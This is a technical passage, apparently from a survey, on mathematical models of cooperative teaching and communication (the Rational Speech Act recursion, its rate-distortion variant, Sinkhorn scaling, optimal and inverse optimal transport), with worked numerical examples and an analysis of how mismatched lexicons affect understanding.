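H is the entropy of the teacher's choices given the hypothesis. It is high when she picks data almost at random and zero when she always uses the same datum for a given hypothesis. E[V] is the expected utility, which is the average log probability the learner assigns to the true hypothesis, minus any costs. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret random choice as effortless and precise choice as effortful, so G balances ease against success, and α sets the weight on success.

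The teacher's equation gives the strategy that maximises G for a fixed learner, and the learner's equation does the same for a fixed teacher. Applying the two in turn is called alternating maximisation. Since neither update can lower G, and G has an upper limit, its value must level off.

Suppose the teacher and learner share a doubly stochastic table, with uniform priors and no costs. The expected utility is then the average of log p over the teacher's choices, which is exactly −H. So

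G = H − αH = (1 − α)H.

If α is below 1, G is highest when H is as large as possible, so the data carry no information. If α is above 1, G is highest when H is zero, which requires a one-to-one code. At α = 1, G is zero for every such table, so all the fixed points have the same objective value, and the cross ratios of M alone determine where the recursion ends.

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that these remain the best strategies when the teacher and learner don't have to share a table, provided M is square and has no zeros. Their result identifies the highest value of G, but the recursion doesn't always reach it. With three data and three hypotheses, the teacher and learner can end up using d1 and d2 for h1, and d3 for both h2 and h3. For α above 1, small departures from this arrangement die out, so the index stays at 2/3, although a one-to-one code would give 1. Unequal costs can also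 produce more than one critical value of α.

### Can more reasoning make communication worse?

Many researchers had assumed that the recursion improves communication at every level. Yuan and colleagues supported this with simulations at α = 1. For each of several sizes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50, they generated 200 random tables in which each entry was 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. They measured accuracy as the cooperative index for the pair of levels they compared. Accuracy rose as the number of rounds increased to 50, and most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

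Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that expected utility can fall. The learner's step can't reduce it, because H depends only on the teacher, so the learner can raise G only by raising expected utility. The teacher's step can reduce it if entropy rises enough to offset the loss. In their simulation with three hypotheses and a table without zeros, expected utility rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9. In the symmetric table at α = 0.8, ten rounds lower p from 0.90 to 0.56 and the index from 0.82 to 0.51.

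They suspect that earlier simulations missed this because the teacher usually started by choosing nearly at random among the data that fit. If her entropy starts at the highest value that the zeros in M allow, it can't increase, and since G can't decrease, expected utility can't end up lower than it began.

Even α = 1 doesn't guarantee improvement. Take two hypotheses and three data:

| | h1 | h2 |
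|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| d2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| d3 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A literal teacher almost never uses d3, and the index is 0.83. If the learner did see d3, he would split his belief evenly between the two hypotheses. The level-1 teacher considers only the learner's beliefs, and a 1/2 chance of being understood is high enough that she sends d3 a third of the time. The index drops to 0.72 after one round and stays there. The row for d3 showed that it fits both hypotheses badly, but the learner's normalisation erased that information. A large penalty for using d3 would restore it.

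### The rate–distortion variant

Zaslavsky and colleagues propose a version of RSA without this tendency to use uninformative data. They take it from rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how accurately a message can come through when it uses a limited number of bits. Instead of rewarding random choice, the new objective penalises the amount of information that the data carry about the hypothesis, I, and the parties minimise

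F = I − α × E[V].

The learner's equation stays the same, but the teacher's becomes

new P_T(d|h) ∝ old P_T(d) × exp(α [log P_L(h|d) − C(d)]),

where old P_T(d) is how often she used d in the previous round, averaged over the hypotheses. A datum that she seldom used before starts at a disadvantage. This is different from a fixed cost, since the frequencies change as the reasoning continues.

At α = 1 with no costs, this version stops at once. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief in h after d is the teacher's old probability of sending d for h, times the prior of h, divided by how often she sends d. Multiplying by that frequency cancels the division, so the teacher's strategy stays the same. In the example with d3, she continues to ignore d3, and the index stays at 0.83.

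The variant has even more fixed points than RSA at α = 1, because any teacher can be part of one, as long as the learner interprets her correctly. All of these fixed points give the same value of F. The extra factor only multiplies whole rows, so if the two versions start from the same M, they have identical cross ratios at every level, but they differ in how often the teacher uses each datum.

Zaslavsky and colleagues illustrate the practical difference between RSA and its rate–distortion variant with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has only a moustache. The teacher can say "hat", "glasses", "moustache" or "friend", which fits all three. At α = 0.5, the best RSA teacher chooses almost uniformly among the words that fit, which conveys little. The best teacher in the variant always says "friend", which is simple but conveys nothing. At α = 3,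 the RSA teacher uses "friend" as a second name for one of the faces, because this adds entropy without confusing the learner. The variant allows that strategy too, but rates using one name per face equally highly. The two versions fit one set of human choices about equally well, so those data give little reason to prefer either.

### Zeros in the lexicon

As in Sinkhorn scaling, zeros in M stay zero in both versions, which rules out some codes whatever the value of α. Zeros also prevent meaning from disappearing when α is below 1. In the two-toy example, if x is the learner's probability of h2 after d1, a full round replaces it with

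x^α / (1 + 2x^α).

At α = 1/2 this settles at x = 1/4, since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2 and (1/2) / (1 + 1) is 1/4. The index rises from 2/3 at level 0 and levels off at 3/4. The light still identifies its toy for certain, so the code can't become useless, but the squeak stays ambiguous however long the parties reason. At α = 1 or above, the index goes to 1.

The example with the faces works the same way without the word "friend". "Hat" fits only the first face, so the only one-to-one code the lexicon allows uses "glasses" for the second and "moustache" for the third. In the simulations by Zaslavsky and colleagues, RSA reached this code at α = 1 and above. Below 1, it improved on the literal learner but stopped at a lower expected utility.

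Reasoners with limited memory may add zeros of their own. Yuan and colleagues had the teacher consider only the k most likely data and the learner only the k most likely hypotheses, treating everything else as impossible. Accuracy went up when both did this, and it rose fastest when k was small. Setting k to 2 worked better than setting it to 1 because it gives the two parties more rounds to adjust to each other. With k = 1, each party quickly commits to a one-to-one mapping, but the two mappings may differ, and neither party can bring back an option it has ruled out.

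Yuan and colleagues also considered whether deep reasoning might produce a code that only the teacher and learner understand. They argue that it can't, because the recursion changes the strength of existing associations between words and meanings but never creates new ones. That argument is much weaker for a graded lexicon, where nearly every word has some small association with every meaning and a high α can amplify any of them.

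Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021) found a possible case of this in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*. They used data from a game in which one person describes one of three coloured squares and another has to pick it out. They trained a neural network to rate how well each word fits each colour, which gave them a lexicon without zeros, and then applied one round of RSA at α = 1.17. Given the human speakers' words, the learner's accuracy rose from 83.4 to 87.3 per cent. But the RSA teacher's words matched people's less often than the literal teacher's did. For one square that a person called "gray", the RSA teacher chose "blue", which separated the target more clearly from the other two squares. Hu and colleagues suggest that the recursion was exploiting the graded lexicon, though they had no data on how people would interpret the unusual words.

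They also used nine small steps of gradient descent to improve the same objective, with a term that kept the strategies close to the lexicon. This learner was right 87.4 per cent of the time, and the teacher matched people's word choices better than the RSA teacher did. Two methods with the same objective can therefore stop at different codes, so the objective alone doesn't predict which words a teacher will use.

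### Putting the selection into the objective

The code RSA selects depends on the starting table and the number of rounds. Jacob and colleagues regard this as a weakness and describe the convergence of such methods as poorly understood. For α = 1, the theorem of Wang and colleagues resolves the question of convergence for finite tables. For other values of α, the argument from G shows that the objective levels off, but not that the strategies themselves converge.

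Their alternative rewards each player for success and penalizes moving away from the default meanings of the words. M now influences the players throughout, and a larger penalty keeps them closer to it. Their algorithm resembles RSA, except that each player responds to the average of the other's strategies over all earlier rounds. They prove that average play approaches a set of equilibria, which may contain more than one.

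This change matters for a pattern that standard RSA can't produce. "I started the car" suggests that the car started normally, while the longer "I got the car to start" suggests that something was unusual. Suppose both phrases are literally true of both situations. All four entries of M are 1, and so is R. The longer phrase has a higher cost and the normal situation has a higher prior, but these only multiply the rows and columns of M by constants, which doesn't change R. Raising R to the power α^k also leaves it at 1, so the two phrases mean the same at every level.

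Jacob and colleagues weight a speaker's reward for each situation by how often that situation arises. The extra effort of the longer phrase therefore counts for more in the common situation, so the speaker avoids the phrase more strongly there. This moves R away from 1, and the longer phrase comes to mean the rare situation.

In longer conversations, the selection problem recurs at every turn. In *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025) extend G to dialogues in which both parties have private information, such as a patient who knows the symptoms and a doctor who knows the medicine. Each turn has its own alternating maximisation, using a version of G that depends on what the parties have said so far. Estienne and colleagues note that no single rule determines where the recursion should start at each turn. In a card game they start from a table of literal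 meanings, with or without a rule against returning to an earlier guess, and in medical dialogues they start from a language model's probabilities for the speaker's next utterance.

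## What does optimal transport add?

Each M leads to one fixed point, but the objective G doesn't determine which one. At α = 1, with uniform priors and no costs, G is zero for every doubly stochastic table. Optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, supplies an objective that includes M and whose only minimum is the table the recursion reaches. It also reveals an easily missed assumption in the recursion about how often the teacher uses each datum.

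### Moving one distribution onto another

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Suppose two depots hold 3/8 and 5/8 of a load of sand, and two building sites need 3/8 and 5/8 of it. A table C lists the cost C_ij of moving one unit of sand from depot i to site j. A plan P is a table whose entry P_ij is the share of the load that goes from depot i to site j. Its rows must sum to the amounts at the depots, and its columns to the amounts needed at the sites. These required sums are called the marginals. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost, Σ C_ij P_ij.

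Suppose each depot is next to one site and can supply it at no cost. Moving a unit of sand from the first depot to the second site costs 0.23, and moving one from the second depot to the first site costs 0.46. The lowest-cost plan has each depot supply only the site next to it, for a total cost of zero.

Marco Cuturi's 2013 version of the problem also rewards plans that spread the sand around. It minimises

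Σ C_ij P_ij − (1/λ) H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P_ij log P_ij.

H is the entropy of the plan, and the sharpness λ sets how little it counts. (*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* prints H without its minus sign, which would reverse its effect.) To find the minimum, attach a multiplier a_i to each row's required sum and b_j to each column's, and set the derivative with respect to P_ij to zero:

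C_ij + (1/λ)(log P_ij + 1) − a_i − b_j = 0.

Solving for P_ij gives

P_ij = u_i × exp(−λC_ij) × v_j,

with u_i = exp(λa_i − 1) and v_j = exp(λb_j). The best plan is therefore the table exp(−λC_ij) with each row and each column multiplied by a constant, and the constants have to bring the rows and columns to their required sums. Sinkhorn scaling finds such constants, or approaches the plan in the limit when some costs are infinite. Only one plan is best, because the entropy term makes the objective strictly convex.

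The sand example comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Text of A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*. At λ = 3, the starting table has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1). Scaling the rows to sum to 3/8 and 5/8 gives (1/4, 1/8) and (1/8, 1/2). The columns then already have the right sums, so the scaling stops. A quarter of the sand now goes to the more distant site, at a total cost of about 0.09.

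### Teaching as transport

In teaching, the two distributions are the prior over hypotheses and the prior over data, and P_ij is how often h_j is true and the teacher sends d_i. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* defines the teacher's cost as

C_ij = −log P_L(h_j|d_i) + S(d_i).

The first term is the learner's surprisal, which is large when he would assign the true hypothesis a low probability after seeing the datum. The second is the expense of using the datum. The learner's cost also has two terms, −log P_T(d_i|h_j) and one that depends on his prior for h_j.

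At λ = 1, with no expense, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the starting table is the learner's table. For a literal learner, this is M with its rows normalised, and scaling it is the familiar recursion. Cooperative inference is therefore the case λ = 1. For any other λ, the starting table is the learner's table with every entry raised to the power λ, and the scaling is the same.

With unequal priors, the scaling works on two joint tables, the learner's P_L(h|d) multiplied by the data prior P_T0(d) and the teacher's P_T(d|h) multiplied by the hypothesis prior P_L0(h).

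The expense of a datum doesn't affect the plan, because it multiplies a whole row of the starting table by a constant, which the row's multiplier u_i cancels. The teacher also doesn't need to know how deeply the learner reasons to find the plan. As Wang and colleagues point out, a literal learner's table and a more sophisticated learner's table have the same cross ratios, so scaling turns both into the same plan. That doesn't guarantee that both learners would understand the teacher equally well.

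### What the plan is best at

The word "optimal" here suggests the best possible communication, but the objective measures something else. At λ = 1, put −log M_ij in place of the cost, which changes the teacher's cost only by a constant for each row. The objective becomes

Σ P_ij log (P_ij / M_ij),

the relative entropy between the plan and M. The optimal plan is the one closest to M, by this measure, among all plans with the required marginals. For other values of λ, it is the plan closest to the table with entries M_ij^λ.

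Take an M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and uniform priors. Dividing by 6 makes the entries sum to 1, and every row and column then sums to 1/2, as required. The plan at λ = 1 is therefore M itself, at a distance of zero. A one-to-one code would always succeed, but its relative entropy is log 1.5, or about 0.41, so it loses. Raising λ moves the plan towards it:

| λ | Probability that a datum conveys its main meaning | Cooperative index |
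|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 7.6 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| infinity | 1 | 1 |

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* also describes the plan as a maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose a statistician knows that data and hypotheses occur together with probabilities u_i × M_ij × v_j, but doesn't know the multipliers u_i and v_j. The likelihood of a sample depends on the multipliers only through the sample's row and column totals, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the table of this form whose totals match the sample's, which is the Sinkhorn plan. Likelihood here measures how well a table fits observed frequencies, so the paper's conclusion that cooperative communication maximises "likelihood of belief transmission" doesn't mean that it maximises the chance of being understood.

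Raising M to the power λ raises every cross ratio to the same power, so the ratio of a smaller diagonal product to a larger one goes to zero as λ grows. An entry that lies on none of the leading diagonals, those with the largest product, must then vanish. If it stayed above some fixed positive value, it would lie on a diagonal whose product also stayed above a fixed positive value, which contradicts the vanishing ratio. With uniform priors, a square M with a single leading diagonal therefore leads to a one-to-one code, while tied leading diagonals lead to a mixture. As λ goes to zero, the positive entries of the powered matrix all approach 1, so if M has no zeros, the data convey nothing in the limit.

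A drawback of high values of λ is that they magnify any difference between the two parties' versions of M. They also do not help when M contains only zeros and ones, since raising these entries to a power does not change them.

Unlike λ, the exponent α in the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is applied again by the teacher in every round. For the symmetric table with p = 0.55, setting λ = 1.2 gives a plan with p = 0.56, and further rounds of scaling don't change it. Setting α = 1.2 raises p to 0.9995 after twenty rounds, which would take a single λ of about 38. For this reason, Zaslavsky and colleagues note that the transport account covers only one iteration of RSA reasoning, except at α = 1, where the two recursions agree at every depth.

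### Earlier models in one table

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* classifies earlier models in a single scheme by how many scaling steps they use and how they set λ. These include Bayesian teaching, in which a teacher picks data in proportion to how strongly those data would lead a Bayesian learner to the target, and the naive utility calculus, a theory that people work out what others want by assuming that those others weigh costs against rewards.

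| Model | Scaling steps | λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning (the rectangle game) | until convergence | fitted to data | probabilistic |
| Cooperative inference | until convergence | 1 | probabilistic |
| Bayesian teaching | 1 | 1 | probabilistic |
| Naive utility calculus | 1 | 1 | probabilistic |
| Rational Speech Act | 1 or 2 | fitted to data | probabilistic |
| Machine teaching | 1 | none | always the best datum |
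| Value alignment between human and robot | 1 | fitted to data | always the best action |

The scheme fits some of these models better than others. It is exact for only one round of RSA, because RSA applies its exponent again in every round. In the value-alignment model, the human's utility is the outcome she expects from the task, so her cost includes more than the other party's surprisal.

Always choosing the best option can also produce a worse code than full scaling with a high λ. Consider this table:

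| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| d2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| d3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A teacher who takes the largest entry in each column sends d1 for both h1 and h2, and never uses d2. Even a learner who knows her rule can't tell h1 from h2, so the index is 2/3. The leading diagonal pairs d1 with h1, d2 with h2 and d3 with h3. Its product is 120, and the next largest is 96, so full scaling approaches an index of 1 as λ grows. Wang and colleagues expect such collisions to become a serious problem in large hypothesis spaces. They add that always picking the maximum makes the plan jump when M changes slightly, whereas the Sinkhorn plan at a fixed λ changes smoothly if M has no zeros.

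### How often the teacher uses each datum

A transport plan must match both marginals. The data prior starts as the teacher's tendency to use each datum, but once scaling reaches a transport plan, it fixes exactly how often she uses each one.

The quota explains the perfect code in the two-toy example. Half of the toys only squeak, and for those the teacher can show only the squeak. With a uniform data prior, she shows the squeak alone in half of all cases. The toys that only squeak account for all of that half, so she never shows the squeak alone for a toy that lights up.

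Suppose instead that the teacher tends to show the squeak alone and has a data prior of 0.6 for it. The extra 0.1 has to go to toys that light up. On seeing the squeak alone, the learner now gives h1 a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, and the index is also 5/6. More reasoning doesn't help, and neither does a larger λ, because M contains only zeros and ones. If the teacher treats her tendency as a cost in the RSA model, with α = 2, the same start leads to a perfect code. She can then weigh the cost against being understood, which a quota doesn't allow.

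The earlier example with the nearly useless datum d3 has the same explanation. Uniform priors over three data require the teacher to use d3 a third of the time, which lowers the index from 0.83 to 0.72. Only reducing d3's share of the data marginal would change this; giving it a high transport cost would have no effect.

Wang, Wang and Shafto (2023), in *Generalized Belief Transport*, replace the strict marginals with penalties for missing them. If the penalty on the data marginal is zero and the hypothesis marginal stays strict, the plan is M with each column rescaled to the prior, and the learner's inference is ordinary Bayesian inference. An infinite penalty on both gives cooperative inference. Removing the entropy term as well gives a deterministic code when the priors are uniform and there are as many data as hypotheses. For the two toys, with a uniform data prior, the penalty on the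 data marginal has this effect:

| Penalty weight | Share of demonstrations that show only the squeak | Learner's probability of h1 after the squeak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| infinite | 1/2 | 1 |

The Bayesian learner in the first row and the cooperative learner in the last have the same M and the same prior over toys. The only difference is that the cooperative learner's inferences must also match a known overall frequency for each demonstration. So a learner who knew how often each demonstration occurs could reach the cooperative answer without thinking about the teacher's reasoning. He could plausibly know these frequencies for words in a language he hears every day, but he is much less likely to know them for a stranger's demonstrations of a new toy.

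The data marginal also determines how transport relates to rate–distortion theory. The information that data carry about hypotheses is I = H(data) + H(hypotheses) − H(P). When both marginals are fixed, the first two terms are constant, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising information. The transport objective is then the expected cost plus I/λ, a trade-off between errors and bits. In standard rate–distortion theory, however, the sender chooses how often to use each signal, as does the teacher in the RSA variant that Zaslavsky and colleagues propose. The variant's objective differs from RSA's only by H(data), so the two would rank strategies identically if the data marginal were fixed.

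### Three red apples

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* compares full scaling with one-step reasoning on a 2013 experiment by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Each of three apples on a table is red or green. A speaker looks at them and says that none, some or all of them are red, and participants bet on the number of red apples. Literally, "some" is true of one, two or three red apples, while "all" is true only of three and "none" only of zero.

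Both models reproduce the inference from "some" to "not all", but they need different priors to fit the bets. The one-step model uses a probability of 0.62 that each apple is red and a λ of 3.4. The full model uses a probability of 0.82 and fits equally well with any λ, since M contains only zeros and ones.

The difference in priors matters a great deal if the data marginal is uniform, because "some" and "all" must then be equally common. At 0.82, three red apples are more likely than one or two together (55 per cent against 44), so the teacher has to say "some" in about a tenth of the cases with three red apples to balance the two words. A learner who hears "some" then gives three red apples a probability of 11 per cent. At 0.62, "some" is already the more common word, and full scaling would reduce that probability to zero. Under the one-step model, it is below 1 per cent. Since each model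 has its own fitted prior, this comparison gives little reason to prefer either. Measuring participants' prior beliefs about the apples would make it a much better test.

The paper's second comparison uses numerals. If "two" literally means at least two, so that it fits two or three red apples, and the other numerals work the same way, the table is triangular. With uniform priors and λ = 1, full scaling then gives each numeral its exact meaning, for an index of 1. A teacher who responds to a literal learner, paired with a learner who interprets her, reaches only 0.5, and a second round raises this to 0.61. People usually take "two" to mean exactly two, and the paper presents this as support for full scaling. But a listener for whom "two" literally means exactly two would do just as well without any reasoning, so the result depends on the literal meaning assumed at the start.

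### Working back from behaviour to costs

An observer often has the opposite problem, with the behaviour in view and the costs behind it unknown. Chiu, Wang and Shafto (2022), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport*, study which cost tables could have produced an observed plan T. If T has no zeros, taking the logarithm of the formula for the optimal plan gives the answer:

C_ij = −(1/λ) log T_ij + a_i + b_j,

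where the a_i and b_j can be any numbers that keep the costs within the allowed range. For m rows and n columns, this family has m + n − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the number of constants, because adding something to every a_i and subtracting it from every b_j changes nothing.

In their example, T has rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). It puts only two independent constraints on the six unknown costs, the cross ratios 3/4 and 2/9, so the possible costs form a four-dimensional family. The scale of the costs is uncertain too. Doubling the assumed λ halves the inferred cost differences, so the observer can't tell weak preferences that are followed consistently from strong preferences that are followed less consistently.

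Different versions of M can therefore produce the same teaching behaviour. An M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and another with rows (20, 10) and (1, 2) lead to the same plan under uniform priors. To convey h2, however, a literal teacher would send d1 a third of the time with the first M and 83 per cent of the time with the second. Full mutual reasoning removes that difference, so an observer can learn less about M from the final plan than from a literal teacher. Some outside knowledge would help, as Chiu and colleagues show that if the columns of M are probabilities that sum to 1, knowing one column determines all the others.

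Earlier methods pick a single cost table by imposing a restriction such as symmetry. Chiu and colleagues instead compute a probability distribution over the whole family of cost tables, which depends on a prior over costs. They tested this on migration between nine European countries from 2002 to 2007. When they added 4 per cent noise to one entry at a time, the predictions were very close to the true figures, for example 454 migrants instead of 452. When they removed that entry, the prediction was 3,699. For two larger flows, 6,635 and 16,560, the predictions with the entry missing were 7,462 and 12,349. A missing entry adds one dimension to the family, and the estimate along that dimension depends on the prior.

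Using several observations of the same system can reduce the effect of noise. In *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport*, Bao, Li and Sun (2026) look for one cost table that explains many plans with different marginals. They prove that two plans can share an exact cost table only if rescaling the rows and columns of one gives the other. Real observations almost never meet that condition, so their method finds the cost table that minimizes the total relative entropy between the observed plans and the predicted ones. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

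In a simulation, fitting one cost table to 20 noisy plans recovered the squared distances between 20 random points with a relative error of 0.012, compared with 0.147 from a single plan and 0.022 from averaging 20 separately inferred tables. One cost table fitted to New York taxi trips in six time windows had a typical error of 4.45 on test data, compared with 4.76 from averaging separate tables and 37.12 from a standard model based on distance.

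The condition for a shared cost table also suggests a test for teaching. If M stays the same while the priors change between settings, the cross ratios of the teacher's choices should stay the same too. At α = 1 this holds at every level of reasoning, so constant cross ratios would support a shared M but would not show how deeply the teacher reasons.

More observations don't shrink the family of possible costs, though. The families for different plans are parallel, so even a hundred plans that agree perfectly leave every a_i and b_j free. Bao and colleagues have to restrict the costs to single out one table, and in the taxi study they assume that a trip costs the same in both directions. A table of data against hypotheses has no such symmetry, so an observer of teaching has to get the missing information elsewhere.

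## What if teacher and learner start from different assumptions?

So far the teacher and learner have worked from the same M and the same priors. Two people can't compare their tables entry by entry, so in practice the tables will differ. If both still reason to the fixed point (a difference in depth is a separate problem), they arrive at two plans, and the index depends on how well those plans match.

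Many differences are harmless. If the teacher and learner have the same priors and their tables have the same cross ratios, they reach the same plan. For example, the learner can rate a demonstration's fit with every toy at half the teacher's value without changing the plan. Differences in an entry that lies on no positive diagonal, such as the squeak's fit with the toy that lights up, don't change it either.

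### How much a small difference matters

Wang and colleagues rely on Richard Sinkhorn's 1972 proof that the fixed point is a continuous function of M. As two tables become more alike, so do their fixed points. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* extends this to the priors, as long as they are all positive and a single plan can meet both sets of marginals. If the teacher and learner each estimate the same M from experience, their plans will therefore converge as that experience grows.

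Continuity doesn't determine how alike the tables must be. Wang and colleagues take a table with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), whose fixed point has 0.5 wherever the table has a 1. Raising the table's first entry from 1 to 1.5 moves the entries of the fixed point by only 0.034. Replacing the zero in the first row with 0.5 moves one entry of the fixed point by 0.155, because the replacement creates a new positive diagonal.

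The first of these changes has little effect because scaling spreads it across the three entries of each diagonal. The ratio of the two diagonal products is now 1.5, so at the fixed point an entry on one diagonal is only 1.14 times (the cube root of 1.5) an entry on the other. A literal learner, by contrast, would move from 0.5 to 0.6.

Full reasoning can also magnify a difference, especially where one party has a zero. In the two-toy example, suppose the learner rates the light's fit with the squeak-only toy as 0.01 instead of 0. His cross ratio is then 100 instead of infinity, which gives p = 10/11. He misreads each of the teacher's demonstrations with probability 1/11, or about 9 per cent, whereas a literal learner with the same table would misread the light only about 1 per cent of the time. If the learner's rating is x instead of 0.01, the probability of error is √x / (1 + √x). At x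 = 0.0001 this is about 0.01, or a hundred times x, and the multiple grows as x shrinks.

Wang and colleagues note that the map from M to the fixed point is not Lipschitz in general, meaning that no single constant, multiplied by the difference between two tables, bounds the difference between their fixed points. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* proves that the map is smooth (it has derivatives of every order) when every entry of M is positive, but its slope can be extremely steep when entries are near zero. A single constant exists only if the entries stay within fixed positive limits, and it gets larger as the lower limit approaches zero.

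Triangular tables, which lead to perfect codes, can be very fragile for this reason. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* gives an example in which the teacher's table has rows (1, 5, 0), (0, 1, 6) and (0, 0, 1), and the learner's table differs only in having 0.1 in the bottom left corner. This creates a second positive diagonal with a product of 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, compared with 1 for the first, and the index falls from 1 to 0.41. To keep the index at 0.9, that entry would have to be below 0.00005.

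Different priors can matter too, but sharing a prior isn't always better. In the two-toy example, a shared belief that the squeak alone makes up 60 per cent of demonstrations lowered the index to 5/6. If only the learner believes this and the teacher assumes 50 per cent, the index is 11/12. If only the teacher believes it, the index is 0.9. Both mismatches give a higher index than the shared belief because one party still has the perfect code.

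### Random differences in large tables

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* reports simulations of how these effects balance out, using square tables of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 rows. Most of the weight in each table was on a few entries. The simulation raised a random 3 per cent of the entries in one party's table, each by the value of the table's largest entry. It compared parties who scaled fully at λ = 1 with parties who stopped after one step, using a million samples for each setting.

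With full scaling, the index fell less, and the total absolute change in the entries of each party's plan was smaller. Full scaling also beat one-step reasoning more often in larger tables, and its advantage was greater when the parties' tables differed. Results were similar for tables with 50 columns and 10 to 200 rows.

Both methods were more robust to changes in the prior over hypotheses than to changes in M, but the comparison is uneven because the runs on priors of different sizes raised 7 per cent of the entries by only 15 per cent of the largest entry.

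The simulations are good evidence about scattered errors. In a table with 400 rows and 400 columns, 3 per cent of the entries is 4,800, and because the errors follow no pattern, their effects can partly cancel. The simulations are much weaker evidence about a teacher and learner who differ systematically, for example because they have learned to group objects differently.

### Why sharper plans can backfire

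A small example shows what a systematic difference can do. The teacher's table is

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| d2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

and the learner's has the two rows swapped. For the teacher, d1 leans towards h1 and d2 is neutral, so she uses d1 more for h1 and d2 more for h2. For the learner, d2 is the datum that leans towards h1, so he reads both the other way round.

The teacher's cross ratio is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5) = 1.5. At λ = 1, she uses the better datum with probability p = √1.5 / (1 + √1.5) = 0.55. If the learner shared her table, the index would be p² + (1 − p)², or 0.505. With the rows swapped it is 2p(1 − p), or 0.495. Almost nothing is lost, because almost nothing was being communicated. For other values of λ, the cross ratio is 1.5 to the power λ:

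| λ | p | Index with a shared table | Index with swapped rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| infinity | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At λ = 10 the learner is usually confident and usually wrong. Nothing in his own table would warn him.

To see why the gains and losses grow together, let p_T be the probability that the teacher uses d1 for h1, and p_L the probability that the learner reads d1 as h1. With two hypotheses and uniform priors,

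index = 1/2 + (2p_T − 1)(2p_L − 1) / 2.

Each bracket is positive if that party leans towards one code and negative if they lean towards the other. Raising λ increases the size of both brackets but never changes their signs. The index rises above 1/2 if the signs match and falls below 1/2 if they differ.

Whether a sharper plan helps therefore depends on how often the parties lean the same way. Suppose they always lean equally strongly, but in opposite directions with probability q. The average index is then 1/2 + (1 − 2q)(2p − 1)²/2, which increases with λ when q is below one half. A sharper plan then does better on average, but when the parties disagree, it makes a mild misunderstanding nearly total.

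*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* simulated 50 × 50 tables, raising 30 per cent of one party's entries by 30 per cent of the largest entry and varying λ from 0.1 to 40. The gap between the index with shared tables and the index with different tables widened as λ increased. It widened most when the entries of M were nearly equal at the start, because a small change could then alter which diagonal had the largest product.

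For this reason, continuity holds at every finite λ but not in the limit. The paper takes an M with two tied leading diagonals and changes it by 2 per cent in two ways, each favouring a different diagonal. As λ grows, the two resulting plans end up a fixed distance apart, and smaller changes would give the same distance. In the triangular example with the stray 0.1, the index falls from 0.41 at λ = 1 to 0.32 at λ = 2, and then towards 0. The paper prints 0.25 for λ = 2, but the cross ratio of 1/9 gives 0.32.

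### Repairing a plan

If one party discovers a difference, they can recompute the plan from the other's table. Smoothness also allows a cheaper repair, which treats the plan as if it changed in a straight line:

new plan ≈ old plan + slope × change in M or the priors.

With two data, two hypotheses and uniform priors, the log-odds of p are (λ/2) log R, so if the entry m11 rises by a small fraction f, p rises by about λ × p(1 − p) × f/2. When λ = 1 and the table has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), p is 0.667. If the teacher learns that the learner's first entry is 2.2, then f is 0.1 and the corrected p is 0.678, compared with an exact answer of 0.677. If the entry is 4, the correction overshoots, giving 0.778 when the exact answer is 0.739, but it is still closer than the original 0.667.

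In larger tables, the correction first raises the changed entry of the plan in proportion. It then adjusts every row and column to keep their sums the same. Solving one set of linear equations gives these adjustments without repeated scaling.

*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* tested this on 100,000 random tables with 50 rows and 2 to 200 columns. It measured how far the corrected plan, the old plan and the plan from one step of fresh scaling each were from the exact new plan. The correction worked very well when M changed, with 3 per cent of its entries raised by half of the largest entry, but it helped only modestly when the data prior changed.

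The method doesn't identify how the teacher's and learner's assumptions differ, and finding that out may be the hardest part. It also relies on a slope, which may not exist where one party has a zero and the other has a positive number. The parties must also agree on who will adjust. If the teacher and learner with swapped rows each adopt the other's table, the mismatch remains and the index is still 0.495.

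### Weaker forms of common ground

Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023) object in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* that earlier models leave out the main difficulty of communicating because they assume perfect shared knowledge. When both parties know M and both priors, the teacher's and learner's transport costs differ only by constants that don't affect the plan, so there is effectively only one agent. The objection applies only partly to the perturbation studies, because they give the teacher and learner different tables, but each still plans as if the other's table matched its own.

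Hao and colleagues instead define common ground as a pair of sets of plans, one containing the plans open to the teacher and the other those open to the learner. Every plan in the teacher's set must match her prior over hypotheses, c, and every plan in the learner's set must match his prior over data, r. The smaller the sets, the more the parties assume about each other. They look for a teacher's plan T and a learner's plan L that minimise

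KL(T | L) + (ε − 1) KL(T | r × c) + δ KL(T's data marginal | L's data marginal),

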